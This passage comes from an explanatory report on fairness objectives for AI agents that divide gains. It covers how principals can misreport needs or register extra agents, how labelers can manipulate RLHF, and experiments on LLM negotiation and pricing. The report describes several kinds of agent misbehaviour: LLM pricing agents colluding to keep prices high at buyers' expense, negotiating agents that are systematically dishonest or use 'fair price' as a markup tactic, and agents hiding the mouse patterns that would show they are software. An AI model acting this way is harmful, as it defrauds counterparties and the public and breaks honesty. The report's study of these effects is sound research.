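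## What new incentives do these objectives create?

Even agents that accept the same standard of fairness need facts to apply it, such as each party's needs, what each could get elsewhere, and the number of parties. The principals supply most of these facts. If an objective depends on a fact, each principal has a reason to misstate it, or to change it at someone else's expense. A platform that divides gains between strangers faces this problem, while a designer who controls every agent and sees every reward mostly avoids it.

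### Claiming to need more

Suppose an AI system divides 100 units between two parties, and each party gets a benefit of 1 per unit. Maximin gives them 50 units each. If the first party falsely claims to get only half as much from each unit, the system equalises the reported benefits at 33.3 by giving the first party 66.7 units and the other 33.3. The first party's real benefit rises from 50 to 66.7, and the other's falls from 50 to 33.3.

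Other welfare functions reward different lies. The table shows how many units the first party receives.

| Welfare function | Claims half its benefit | Tells the truth | Claims twice its benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | any split ties | 100 |
| Nash product | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 2 | 58.6 | 50 | 41.4 |
| Minimum | 66.7 | 50 | 33.3 |

Maximizing the sum of benefits gives each unit to the party that reports gaining the most from it, so a party can get more by exaggerating its benefit. Suppose two parties divide 100 units and each truly gains 1 per unit. If one reports honestly, the other can get everything by claiming 1.01 per unit. Maximin instead rewards a party for understating its benefit, but its share grows more gradually as the lie gets bigger. To get 90 units, it would have to claim a ninth of its true benefit.

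Rescaling a party's benefits does not change which division maximizes the Nash product, so neither claim has any effect. For the same reason, the objective does not compensate for real need, and a party that truly gets half the benefit per unit still receives only 50 units. A party can still gain by lying in other ways. If it claims that its benefit grows with the square of what it receives, perhaps on the grounds that small quantities are useless to it, it gets 66.7 units.

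If both parties tell the same lie under maximin, the split returns to 50 units each, which is harmless when their needs are equal. But suppose the first party really does get half as much benefit per unit as the second. With honest reports, both would end up with a benefit of 33.3. If the second party falsely makes the same claim as the first, the first ends up with a benefit of 25 and the second with 50.

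Reward sharing and inequity aversion depend on reported income, so principals have a reason to hide theirs. When two parties share everything equally, a principal that conceals 10 units keeps all 10 instead of 5. Hiding income also makes a partner look further behind than it is, which increases an inequity-averse agent's guilt penalty.

Audits can deter false claims, but they may need large penalties. Suppose an auditor checks one claim in ten, and a liar who gets caught goes back to 50 units and pays a fine. Lying gains 16.7 units nine times out of ten, so the fine must be at least 150 units, more than the whole pool. If the auditor checks half the claims, a fine of 16.7 units is enough, but the auditor also audits five times as many honest parties. Auditors can also check a bank balance much more easily than they can check how much someone benefits from a unit.

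### Rules that make honesty the best policy

Instead of checking claims, a designer can look for a rule under which no party can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Economists call such a rule strategy-proof. Giving each party 50 units regardless of what it reports is strategy-proof, but the split can't adjust to need. In the example with one needier party, the lowest benefit is 25 instead of 33.3.

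Developers face the same problem when they train language models on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people called labelers compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. A variant called MaxMin-RLHF maximises the benefit to the least satisfied labeler. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a labeler can manipulate this variant. Option A contains half a unit of each of two features, and option B contains three quarters of a unit of the first feature and none of the second. The first labeler values only the first feature, and the second values both equally.

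| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler, true benefit | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| First labeler, false report | 0 | 0.75 |
| Second labeler, true benefit | 0.5 | 0.375 |

With honest reports, A has the higher minimum. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature, A's reported minimum falls to 0, so the method picks B and that labeler's true benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Under maximin, a person's claim that an option would be terrible for them therefore works rather like a veto.

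Methods that maximise the sum of everyone's welfare are no safer from manipulation. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a single strategic labeler can reduce the group's welfare almost to nothing. The labeler does this by pretending to strongly prefer a feature that nobody cares about but that comes with the labeler's favourite option.

They also prove that, with k labelers, any strategy-proof method may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average welfare. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. If people can have any preferences over three or more options, a strategy-proof rule without randomness must either let one fixed person decide or limit the choice to two options. Suppose one of ten labelers always decides, and its favourite option is worth 1 to it and almost nothing to the others. Another option might be worth almost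 1 to all ten, but the rule would not choose it. The 1/k result is a worst case for average welfare, but the minimum in this example is just as bad, at almost 0 instead of almost 1.

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a partial remedy for labelers who misreport their values. Their method estimates how much each labeler values each feature and then uses the median. Suppose three labelers value a feature at −1, 0.1 and 0.2. The average is negative, so averaging would leave the feature out, and the third labeler could get it included by claiming 10 instead of 0.2. The median would still be 0.1 after that claim. The guarantee against lying requires that the model can adjust each feature independently. Even then, labelers may gain slightly from lying, because the method infers values from a limited number of comparisons.

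The median rule, however, gives up the maximin aim. In this example it includes the feature, which leaves the first labeler worse off by 1 and the other two better off by only 0.3 in total. The rule resists exaggeration by ignoring how much anyone stands to lose, which a maximin objective is meant to take into account. The method's welfare guarantee also depends on the median being close to the average, which it isn't when a minority has far more at stake.

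### When one system learns by watching several people

An AI system can also learn what people want by watching what they do. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies one system that watches several people perform a task and then acts for all of them. It applies a version of the same theorem for rules that involve chance and reaches the same kind of conclusion. It also shows that, for at least one common family of learning methods, a profitable lie is not too hard to work out.

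Those methods match the average of what people demonstrate, so each person can pull the average towards their own ideal. Suppose one person wants the system to do 8 units of some activity and another wants 2. If both are honest, it does 5. If the first person demonstrates 14 instead, the average is 8, which is what that person wanted. An earlier paper with the same title, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), found in a small grid world that a person did best by being honest when the other person had similar tastes, but not when the other person's tastes were very different.

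People have more reason to be honest if they receive the outcomes they demonstrate. Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random. One voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Of the other two, one votes for the second option and one for the third. If the first voter is honest, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to them on average. If they vote for the second option instead, it wins and they get 0.4, so they do better by lying. Now suppose each person also receives the option they voted for, once, before the system acts. An honest vote is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 to the first voter, more than the 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 they would get by lying.

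In this voting game, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that such consequences reduce the share of possible preferences under which lying can benefit someone from a third to a ninth. If the consequences matter enough, honesty is always best. But people then have to do much of the work they wanted the AI to do. It is also not obvious how to apply this remedy to labelers, who rate answers they will never use.

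Another limit is that guarantees of truthful reporting normally cover one rule at a time. When several principals each set their own rules for the same people, an arbitrarily small change in one principal's rule can destroy another's guarantee, according to *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (2026). A platform with a strategy-proof rule could lose its guarantee because another platform changed its terms.

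### Leaving the work to others

Suppose five agents share their output equally, and one of them can do a job that yields 10 but costs its principal 4. The group would gain 6, but the worker's principal would receive only a fifth of the output, 2, and so lose 2. This principal understands the situation perfectly and has a good reason to supply a cheaper agent or less computing time. The idle agents in earlier training experiments, by contrast, mostly had trouble learning which of their actions led to reward.

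Partial sharing helps only if the worker keeps more than 40% of the output, but cooperation can require agents to keep less. In Cleanup, seven agents cooperated best when each kept about a quarter of its own reward. A share that small may give their principals too little reason to pay for good agents, even though it gets the agents to look after the river.

Maximin creates the same problem when the parties are equally well off and a planner can move output between them, because the planner spreads any extra output among all of them. If the planner also counts the cost of the work, the worker gets its 4 back plus 1.2, a fifth of the remaining 6, so the job is worth doing. But the planner now has to know the cost, so the worker again has an incentive to misreport, for example by claiming that the job cost 8.

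The designer could instead reward each party for its own contribution. That restores the incentive to work, but it requires a way to measure contributions, and it gives the smallest rewards to the parties who can contribute least.

A more elaborate solution pays every party the group's whole gain. Each party then wants whatever is best for the group, but someone outside it has to fund the payments. *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (2021) describes how two parties can abuse such a scheme. In each round, a project is worth either 1,000 or −1 to each party, and it goes ahead if the values they report add up to more than zero. Each party receives its own benefit plus a payment equal to the value the other reported.

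Suppose the project is worth −1 to the first party, which reports 1,000. If the other party also reports 1,000, the project would have gone ahead anyway, so the first party loses nothing by lying and the other party gets 1,001 more. If the other party reports −1, the liar loses 2 and the other party gains 999. Over many rounds, both do much better if they always report 1,000, at the funder's expense. They can do this without an agreement, since each can continue for as long as the other does.

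### Investing in threats

Under a rule that gives both parties equal gains over their fallbacks, a party can do better by improving its fallback, even if it never uses that fallback. Two parties with fallbacks of 0 split 100 units evenly. If the first raises its fallback to 20, there are 80 units of gain to divide, so it gets 20 + 40 = 60. That is 10 more than before, so it would be willing to spend up to 10 on the improvement. If the improvement costs 8 and is open to both, each party does better by making it, whatever the other does. But when both make it, they split the 100 evenly again, and each is left with 42 after the cost.

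| First party, second party | Second does nothing | Second invests |
|---|---|---|
| **First does nothing** | 50, 50 | 40, 52 |
| **First invests** | 52, 40 | 42, 42 |

The fairness rule creates a prisoner's dilemma. Both parties invest, and they still split the 100 evenly but waste a combined 16.

A party can gain just as much by damaging the other side's fallback. If both parties could get 20 elsewhere, they again split evenly. If the first party signs an exclusive contract with the second's only other supplier, the second's fallback drops to 0 and the first gets 60. Maximizing the Nash product gives the same results here, because both parties value each unit equally.

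When maximin and the sum are calculated only from final results, they don't depend on the parties' fallbacks, so neither directly rewards a party for investing in a better one. The drawback is that a party with a good fallback may refuse the deal.

A compromise is to count only fallbacks that existed before the negotiation began, and to ignore any damage one party has since done to the other's fallbacks. But a party whose fallbacks have improved since then may still walk away, and the cutoff rewards parties that prepared before it. Fallbacks are easier to audit than needs, because a rival offer can come with a signed document.

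### Registering more agents

When maximin and the Nash product count each agent as a party with the same needs, a principal can gain by registering extra agents, which cost very little when they are software. Suppose a platform uses either objective to divide a pool of 120, so that every agent taking part gets an equal share. Two principals with one agent each would get 60 apiece. If one of them registers three agents, each agent gets 30, so that principal gets 90 and its rival gets 30.

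Splitting can also hide inequality. If a principal divides its 90 evenly among three accounts, each holds 30, the same as the rival's only account. An inequity-averse agent that compares accounts would find no inequality. The median rule for training language models is vulnerable too, since a group that controls more than half of the labeler accounts controls the median.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay had a similar problem in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues attribute this partly to how extreme the messages were, which is a form of exaggeration, and partly to how many there were. Their remedy, making people live with the results of what they demonstrate, mainly addresses the exaggeration.

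The natural remedy for splitting is to divide the pool among principals instead of agents, which requires knowing which agents act for whom. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, propose that agents should disclose their purpose and the principal who authorised them. They mainly want to stop websites from blocking legitimate agents, but the same disclosure would help count principals. Disclosure would be a large change from current practice, since many agents now work through their users' own logged-in browsers, and some avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that would reveal they are software.

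Verifying identities reduces privacy, because whoever runs the check learns who is behind each deal. It also doesn't settle what counts as one party. If each principal gets an equal share, a company can get three shares by registering three subsidiaries, each with genuine identity papers. A cooperative of 300 farmers represented by one agent would get only as much as a single person.

### When fairness among sellers harms buyers

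The incentives described so far affect parties whose results the objective counts. An objective can do at least as much harm to people it leaves out. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and the market price is 100 minus the total quantity they sell. As rivals, each sells 33.3 units. If they share profits equally, each does best by selling 25. The resulting higher price reduces buyers' surplus, which is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay.

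| | Rivals | Shared profits |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 33.3 | 50 |
| Each seller's profit | 1,111 | 1,250 |
| Buyers' surplus | 2,222 | 1,250 |
| Total | 4,444 | 3,750 |

The sellers together gain 278, and the buyers lose 972. An objective that raises the lower of the two profits leads to the same price as one that raises their sum. Milder concern for the other seller raises the price less, to 38.5 if each agent puts a weight of 0.2 on the other's profit. Guilt can hold the price at 50, because with a guilt weight of 0.5 or more, neither seller wants to sell more than 25 while the other sells 25. These agents do very well by the usual measures, with equal results and a higher minimum. This harm to buyers can't appear in Cleanup and Harvest, because those environments have no customers.

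Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, observed this kind of restraint in agents built on Gemini Pro. In each round, two agents each chose a quantity and earned, for each unit, 15 minus their combined quantity. Both began at 5, the equilibrium for selfish players. One then cut to 4, the other followed, and by the fifth round both had settled at 3.75, which maximises their joint profit.

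The agents' written reasoning relied heavily on fairness. The paper calls the result socially optimal, but its total includes only the two players' payoffs. If they were selling to the public, their profits would rise from 25 to 28.1 each, while buyers' surplus would fall from 50 to 28.1. The prompts may have contributed to the cooperation, since the one for a related bidding game explained how everyone could gain by bidding less. Cooperation broke down when the two agents' circumstances differed a lot, and near the end of the game.

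### Language models that set prices

Language models can keep prices high even when each is told to pursue only its own user's profit. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for itself. Prices settled above the competitive level, and with one wording of the instructions, the pair's profits came close to a monopolist's. A recent version of the paper reports the same pattern with GPT-5.2.

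To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound completed runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices. On average, agents also followed a rival's price cuts and increases with their own. This is a form of conditional cooperation, which protects agents from exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma but also protects sellers' high prices from competition.

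Agents can collude without a firm intending it. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that optimising agents' prompts for profit made collusion more stable, and that the collusion carried over to similar markets not used in the optimisation. Sellers can also collude without charging similar prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes experiments in which language-model firms with several products divided the markets among themselves without communicating.

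Differences between sellers offer some protection against collusion, but the evidence is mixed. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 agents compete with each other and with other kinds of seller.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
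| One patient agent and one simpler learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found collusion in markets with four sellers, using small models from four companies, although markets with four or five sellers look fairly safe in this table. On a scale from 0% (competitive profit) to 100% (monopoly profit), markets of four Claude agents reached 79%, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents set prices so high that they lost customers and gained nothing. Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets with Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets they combined, and only the mixture of all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

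In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini held the highest stable price, but the DeepSeek and Claude agents earned more by charging slightly less. Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. An agent that keeps its price high for the sake of the group can therefore harm buyers and still earn less than the other sellers. This also complicates enforcement, because the firm whose agent raised the price may not be the one that profited.

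Most of these agents had no fairness objective, so we can't tell from the experiments how much difference one would make. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, come closest to testing this. They trained one version of GPT-4o to be self-interested and another to give weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it did. That principle favours the monopoly price if it is applied only to the sellers, yet the moral version set the lowest prices. When instructions encouraged high prices, its prices were above the competitive level but below those of both the self-interested version and ordinary GPT-4o. Its prices fell well below the competitive level when the instructions encouraged competition. The reason is unclear, since the economic games behind the training data had no customers, but the result suggests that a moral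 objective won't always make sellers collude.

### Remedies for collusion

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies for collusion between pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, using the wording that had led to the highest prices in the original GPT-4 experiment. The last column uses a scale on which 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

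| Remedy | Average price | Position on scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| Warning in the prompt that someone is monitoring the market | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 |

The warning takes almost no effort to add, but prices stayed above the competitive level in most runs. In an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues that Lee describes, a ban in the prompt didn't reduce collusion, while an external enforcement mechanism did.

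Expected damages worked better. The regulator reduced each seller's profit by an amount that grew with the seller's past overcharges and with the probability of detection, which rose with the average price. The agents didn't know the formula and showed no clear sign of noticing it. But to calculate an overcharge, a regulator needs a good estimate of the competitive price, which is easy to get in a simulation but hard to get in a real market.

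The third seller had the largest effect, even though its prices were centred on the old competitive level. This remedy requires a real business willing to sell. It also pushed prices below the new competitive level, and prices that low may not be sustainable. Garra tested one model and ran each condition only seven times per prompt, so the ranking is tentative.

Audits of pricing agents would have to cover the information the agents receive and how they set prices, as well as the model and its instructions. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that saw the full price history and set a price every round kept prices high. Prices moved towards competitive levels when agents instead received a summary of their own profits and chose a probability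 distribution over prices every 25 rounds.

The most direct way to protect buyers is to count them in the objective, but the result depends on how many parties they count as. The table uses the earlier example of two sellers without costs.

| Objective | Price | Each seller's profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum over the two sellers | 50 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Minimum over the sellers and all buyers as one party | 50 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
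| Minimum over the sellers and ten identical buyers | 9.1 | 413 | 4,132 |
| Sum over everyone | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

Counting all buyers as one party leaves the price at the monopoly level, because at that price they already get as much as each seller. Counting them as ten parties lowers the price to 9.1, but each seller then earns much less than the 1,111 it would earn as an ordinary rival. No seller would choose such an objective for its own agent, so someone with authority over both sellers would have to impose it and measure the buyers' surplus. Ordinary competition already gives buyers a surplus of 2,222 without either requirement, which is a good reason not to give competing sellers' agents objectives that include each other's profits.

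## How do today's AI agents divide gains between the people they represent?

People already use language-model agents to buy, sell and negotiate for them, usually telling the agents to get a good deal without giving them an explicit fairness objective. The other side's share then depends on the tendencies the models acquired in training and on which model the other side uses. Most of the agents described in this section had no egalitarian objective, so any even splits they reached had other causes.

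### A week of trading at Anthropic

The closest thing to a field test is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up a market for 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend, and it posted listings and haggled without being able to consult them. In the run whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

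The company ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest, instead. Because of this random assignment, differences in results are probably due to the models. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each gap is about a fifth of the median price of $12, or an eighth of the mean price of $20. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

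People with the weaker agent hardly noticed. Participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Haiku's deals averaged 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. These averages are weak evidence, because deals that are unfair in opposite directions cancel out. But Opus users were also only slightly more satisfied with their deals, and the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. Ordinary customers would presumably find it even harder to tell that they had a weak agent, because they wouldn't see the results of all four runs as these participants did.

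Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less. With only 69 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The participants were also colleagues, some of whom wanted their agents to be nice, and Anthropic had not tried to make the market very competitive.

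### When one side has the better agent

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar advantage in simulated sales of real cars, electronics and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The table compares DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest of the nine models tested, with the much older GPT-3.5.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail price |
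|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% |

Compared with deals between two DeepSeek-R1 agents, buyers represented by one of three weaker models paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers represented by one received 7% to 14% less. These percentages refer to the price, so the sellers' profits fell by a larger percentage. For example, if a product costs the seller 80 and would otherwise sell for 100, a 14% lower price cuts the profit from 20 to 6.

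Buyers' agents also bargained less when they had more to spend. The average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the budgets at which they bargained most and least. Some weaker agents with budgets above the retail price paid more than retail, often after telling the seller their budget, which Zhu and colleagues had instructed them not to reveal unless necessary. The agents didn't know whether the seller was richer than the buyer, so paying more on behalf of richer buyers did not necessarily favor the poorer party, though it may look egalitarian.

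### The same role, a different provider

Strength explains less when the two agents come from different companies. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied a buyer and a seller who must agree on the size of an order and the payment for it. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low, and both get nothing if they don't agree within ten rounds. When both sides used the same model, buyers got on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's Gemini models and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The next table shows the buyer's share for every pairing of the strongest model tested from each company.

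| Buyer's agent | Seller: GPT-5.2 | Seller: Gemini 3 Pro | Seller: Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

Every buyer did best against Qwen sellers, so the 91% has a lot to do with how readily Qwen concedes. Liang and Xu consider Gemini the strongest in deals between providers, partly because its buyers averaged 67%. However, that average includes deals with Qwen sellers, while Qwen buyers' deals with Qwen sellers are excluded because both sides have the same provider. Against the same GPT and Gemini sellers, Qwen buyers got more than Gemini buyers did.

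If one model represented both sides of many such deals, its tendencies would shift money from one group of principals to another without anyone choosing that outcome, just as presumably nobody at Alibaba chose a split of 91 to 9.

Among models from the same company, the stronger one did get more, as in Anthropic's market. A GPT-5-mini buyer got 35% from a GPT-5.2 seller, whereas a GPT-5.2 buyer got 52% from a GPT-5-mini seller. Weak models also sometimes accepted contracts that lost them money, despite instructions to reject them. One side did this in 36% of negotiations between two GPT-4o-mini agents. The strongest models never did it when they negotiated with copies of themselves.

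Both agents' prompts stated how much of a deal's value each side would lose with every round of delay, and these figures affected the split more than any other factor. In bargaining theory, the side that loses more from delay has to settle for less. When the buyer lost 60% per round and the seller 10%, theory predicted that the buyer would get about 13% of the gains, but the buyer agents got 40%. With the figures reversed, theory predicted 91% for the buyer, and the buyer agents got 71%. Both results are closer to an even split than the theory predicts.

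The splits leaned towards the middle in all nine models. GPT-5.2 often reasoned about fair splits, but Gemini 3 Pro openly discussed the difference in patience and claimed 82% to 92% of the gains in its first offers. At least in Gemini's case, the relatively even results probably came more from two agents haggling than from either one's concern for the other.

The experiment's main factors explained only 15% of the variation in buyers' shares, and differences in patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation. A principal could still gain by overstating its patience in the prompt. When delay cost the seller 30% per round, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if the prompt gave the cost as 10%. However, the experiment also gave the buyer's agent this false figure as fact, whereas a real counterpart would have to be persuaded of it.

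### An even split of what?

In Anthropic's market, one agent asked $75 for a folding bike, another offered $55, and they settled on $65. Splitting the difference between two offers may not split the gains evenly. Suppose a seller would accept anything above $40 and a buyer would pay up to $100. A price of $70 gives each a gain of $30. If the seller opens at $110 and the buyer at $60, the midpoint is $85, and the seller gains $45 while the buyer gains $15. An agent that always splits the difference therefore rewards whoever makes the more extreme opening offer.

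Today's AI agents seem to be weak at dividing gains. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that agents could accurately infer what the other side valued but didn't reliably use this to get a better deal. The opening offers largely determined the final agreement. Asking agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession made single turns look more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

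Agents can also use the word "fair" as a sales tactic. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) describes one Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent selling a bag of rice to another. The seller would have accepted $1.29 but offered the rice at a "fair price" of $1.95, a 51% markup. In the paper's experiments, agents with private information were systematically dishonest and their partners were mildly credulous, but the dishonesty did not lead to better deals.

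An appeal to fairness can also end badly for both sides. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a negotiation between two Claude Sonnet 5 agents that included a suggestion to find "a fair middle ground". A safeguard blocked the trade, and both got nothing. In other negotiations over a single good, Sonnet tried to accept offers that would have left its side worse off, even though it knew the good's value or cost to that side.

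People use simple standards of fairness too. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two language models and with Bayesian agents in a game of trading coloured chips. Players traded in groups of three. Everyone valued a green chip at 50 cents, but each player had private values for the other colours. The Bayesian agents were programs that estimated the other players' values from the trades those players accepted, then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves.

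| Players | Typical proposal | Share of the possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| People | As many chips offered as requested | 54% to 69% |
| GPT-4o | More chips offered than requested | Similar to people |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | More chips offered than requested | 42% to 45% |
| Bayesian agents | Fewer chips offered than requested | 74% to 80% |

Swapping chips one for one often divides the gains unevenly. Suppose a green chip is worth 50 cents to both players, while a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one and 55 to the other. If the first player trades a blue chip for the second player's green one, the first gains 30 cents and the second gains 5. But the players couldn't see each other's values, so trading one for one was perhaps the best standard available to them.

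The language models' proposals usually gained them little and sometimes lost them money, but this generosity did little harm here because the other models in the group were just as generous. Qian and colleagues kept each kind of player in separate groups, so they didn't test a language model against a Bayesian agent. The model would probably do badly. Both language models are from 2024, and newer ones may bargain differently.

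An even split can still waste most of what the parties could have gained. If a longer lease is worth 200 to a landlord and the lost flexibility is worth 50 to the tenant, extending the lease and lowering the rent by 125 makes each of them 75 better off. Agents that negotiate only the rent will miss this trade. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on contracts with several such terms. The agents reached agreement easily but often missed these trades. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 42 out of 100 on a scale that rewards deals with a high total benefit.

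### Envy and guilt in language models

Researchers can also measure a model's concern for others with the envy and guilt weights described earlier. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) estimates these weights for Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, in the ultimatum game. The model divided pools of 2 to 10 units in whole numbers, 100 times for each set-up. As the proposer it offered nearly half, and as the responder it accepted almost any positive offer. The estimated weights were 0.45 for envy and 0.54 for guilt.

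Corazzini and colleagues argue that this reverses the human pattern, citing envy weights of 0.6 to 1.0 and guilt weights of 0.2 to 0.3 for people. The contrast is less clear in other data. Compared with Nunnari and Pozzi's averages for people (0.47 for envy and 0.33 for guilt), Gemma's envy weight looks ordinary and only its guilt weight is high. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), the guilt weight was larger than the envy weight for 68% of the people who made choices.

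However, Gemma's envy weight may be lower than estimated. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder with an envy weight of 0.45 rejects any share below 24%, while a responder that accepts 1 unit out of 10 has an envy weight of at most 0.125. The higher estimate may come from the smaller pools, where a single unit is a large share.

An agent with high guilt and low envy does badly against a hard bargainer. Suppose an agent like Gemma and a selfish agent divide 100 units twice, each proposing once. With a guilt weight above 0.5, the Gemma-like agent offers 50. The selfish agent offers 1 if it knows its partner will accept anything.

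| Gemma-like agent's envy | Its total | Selfish agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts any positive offer | 51 | 149 |
| Weight of 0.45 | 74 | 126 |

Two Gemma-like agents would get 100 each, so testing the model only against itself would not reveal the problem. A designer could fix much of it by having the agent reject low offers. People might well accept this, since *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found no objection to language models that enforce fairness when they respond to offers.

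Not every model keeps giving when its partner stops cooperating. In the quantity game described in the last section, Yao and colleagues waited until two Gemini agents had settled into cooperation, then made one suddenly overproduce. The other raised its quantity from 3.75 to 5, then returned to 3.75 once its partner had cut production sharply. These choices correspond to a weight on the partner's profit of 1, then 0, then 1 again. Yao and colleagues inferred the weights from the same choices the weights were meant to explain, so the good fit is weak evidence that the agent reasons this way. But the choices look like conditional cooperation, which would protect a principal much better than Gemma's pattern.

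Such measurements also may not carry over from one task to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated how much weight language models gave to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Estimates from standard preference tests did not consistently predict the models' choices in three social dilemmas. Behavioural models fitted to one dilemma better predicted choices in another. Gemma's choices in a one-shot game over a few units may therefore be a poor guide to how it would negotiate a contract.

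### Agents told to be fair

Abels and colleagues also gave agents 24 different profiles describing what to prioritize. The agents' choices broadly reflected these priorities, but how closely depended on the model, the game and the priority. This suggests that a prompt can lead an agent to give fairness more weight, but doesn't determine how much more.

A hospital experiment in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tests maximin more directly. Two agents debated how to share scarce resources, such as three intensive care beds and two ventilators, among eight patients. One agent could consult documents on an ethical framework. Its partner either had no such guidance or had instructions to favour certain demographic groups over clinical need. After three rounds, each agent submitted its own final allocation.

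The table shows the share of needs met for the worst-off patient, averaged over 50 patient groups. Prioritarian guidance gives extra weight to benefits for disadvantaged patients, and care ethics gives extra weight to vulnerable ones.

| Guidance | Guided agent, ordinary partner | Guided agent, biased partner | Biased partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Rawlsian | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
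| Egalitarian | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Care ethics | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Prioritarian | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Rawlsian guidance led to a much better result for the worst-off patient than utilitarian guidance did. But three other frameworks did slightly better on this measure, even though maximising it is the goal of the Rawlsian framework. The agent seems to have followed the general aim of the documents without working out which allocation would satisfy them best. A designer who wants the highest possible minimum would do better to have a program calculate the allocation.

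Under pressure from a biased partner, the Rawlsian agent's score fell by about 11%, so it mostly kept its commitment. But it did little to persuade its partner, whose final allocation left the worst-off patient with almost nothing. Chaki and colleagues argue that debate can lead to a fairer joint allocation than either agent would have chosen alone. However, the scores in the table are for two separate allocations, and a hospital would have to pick one. If it picked the biased agent's, patients would benefit little from the other agent's fairness.

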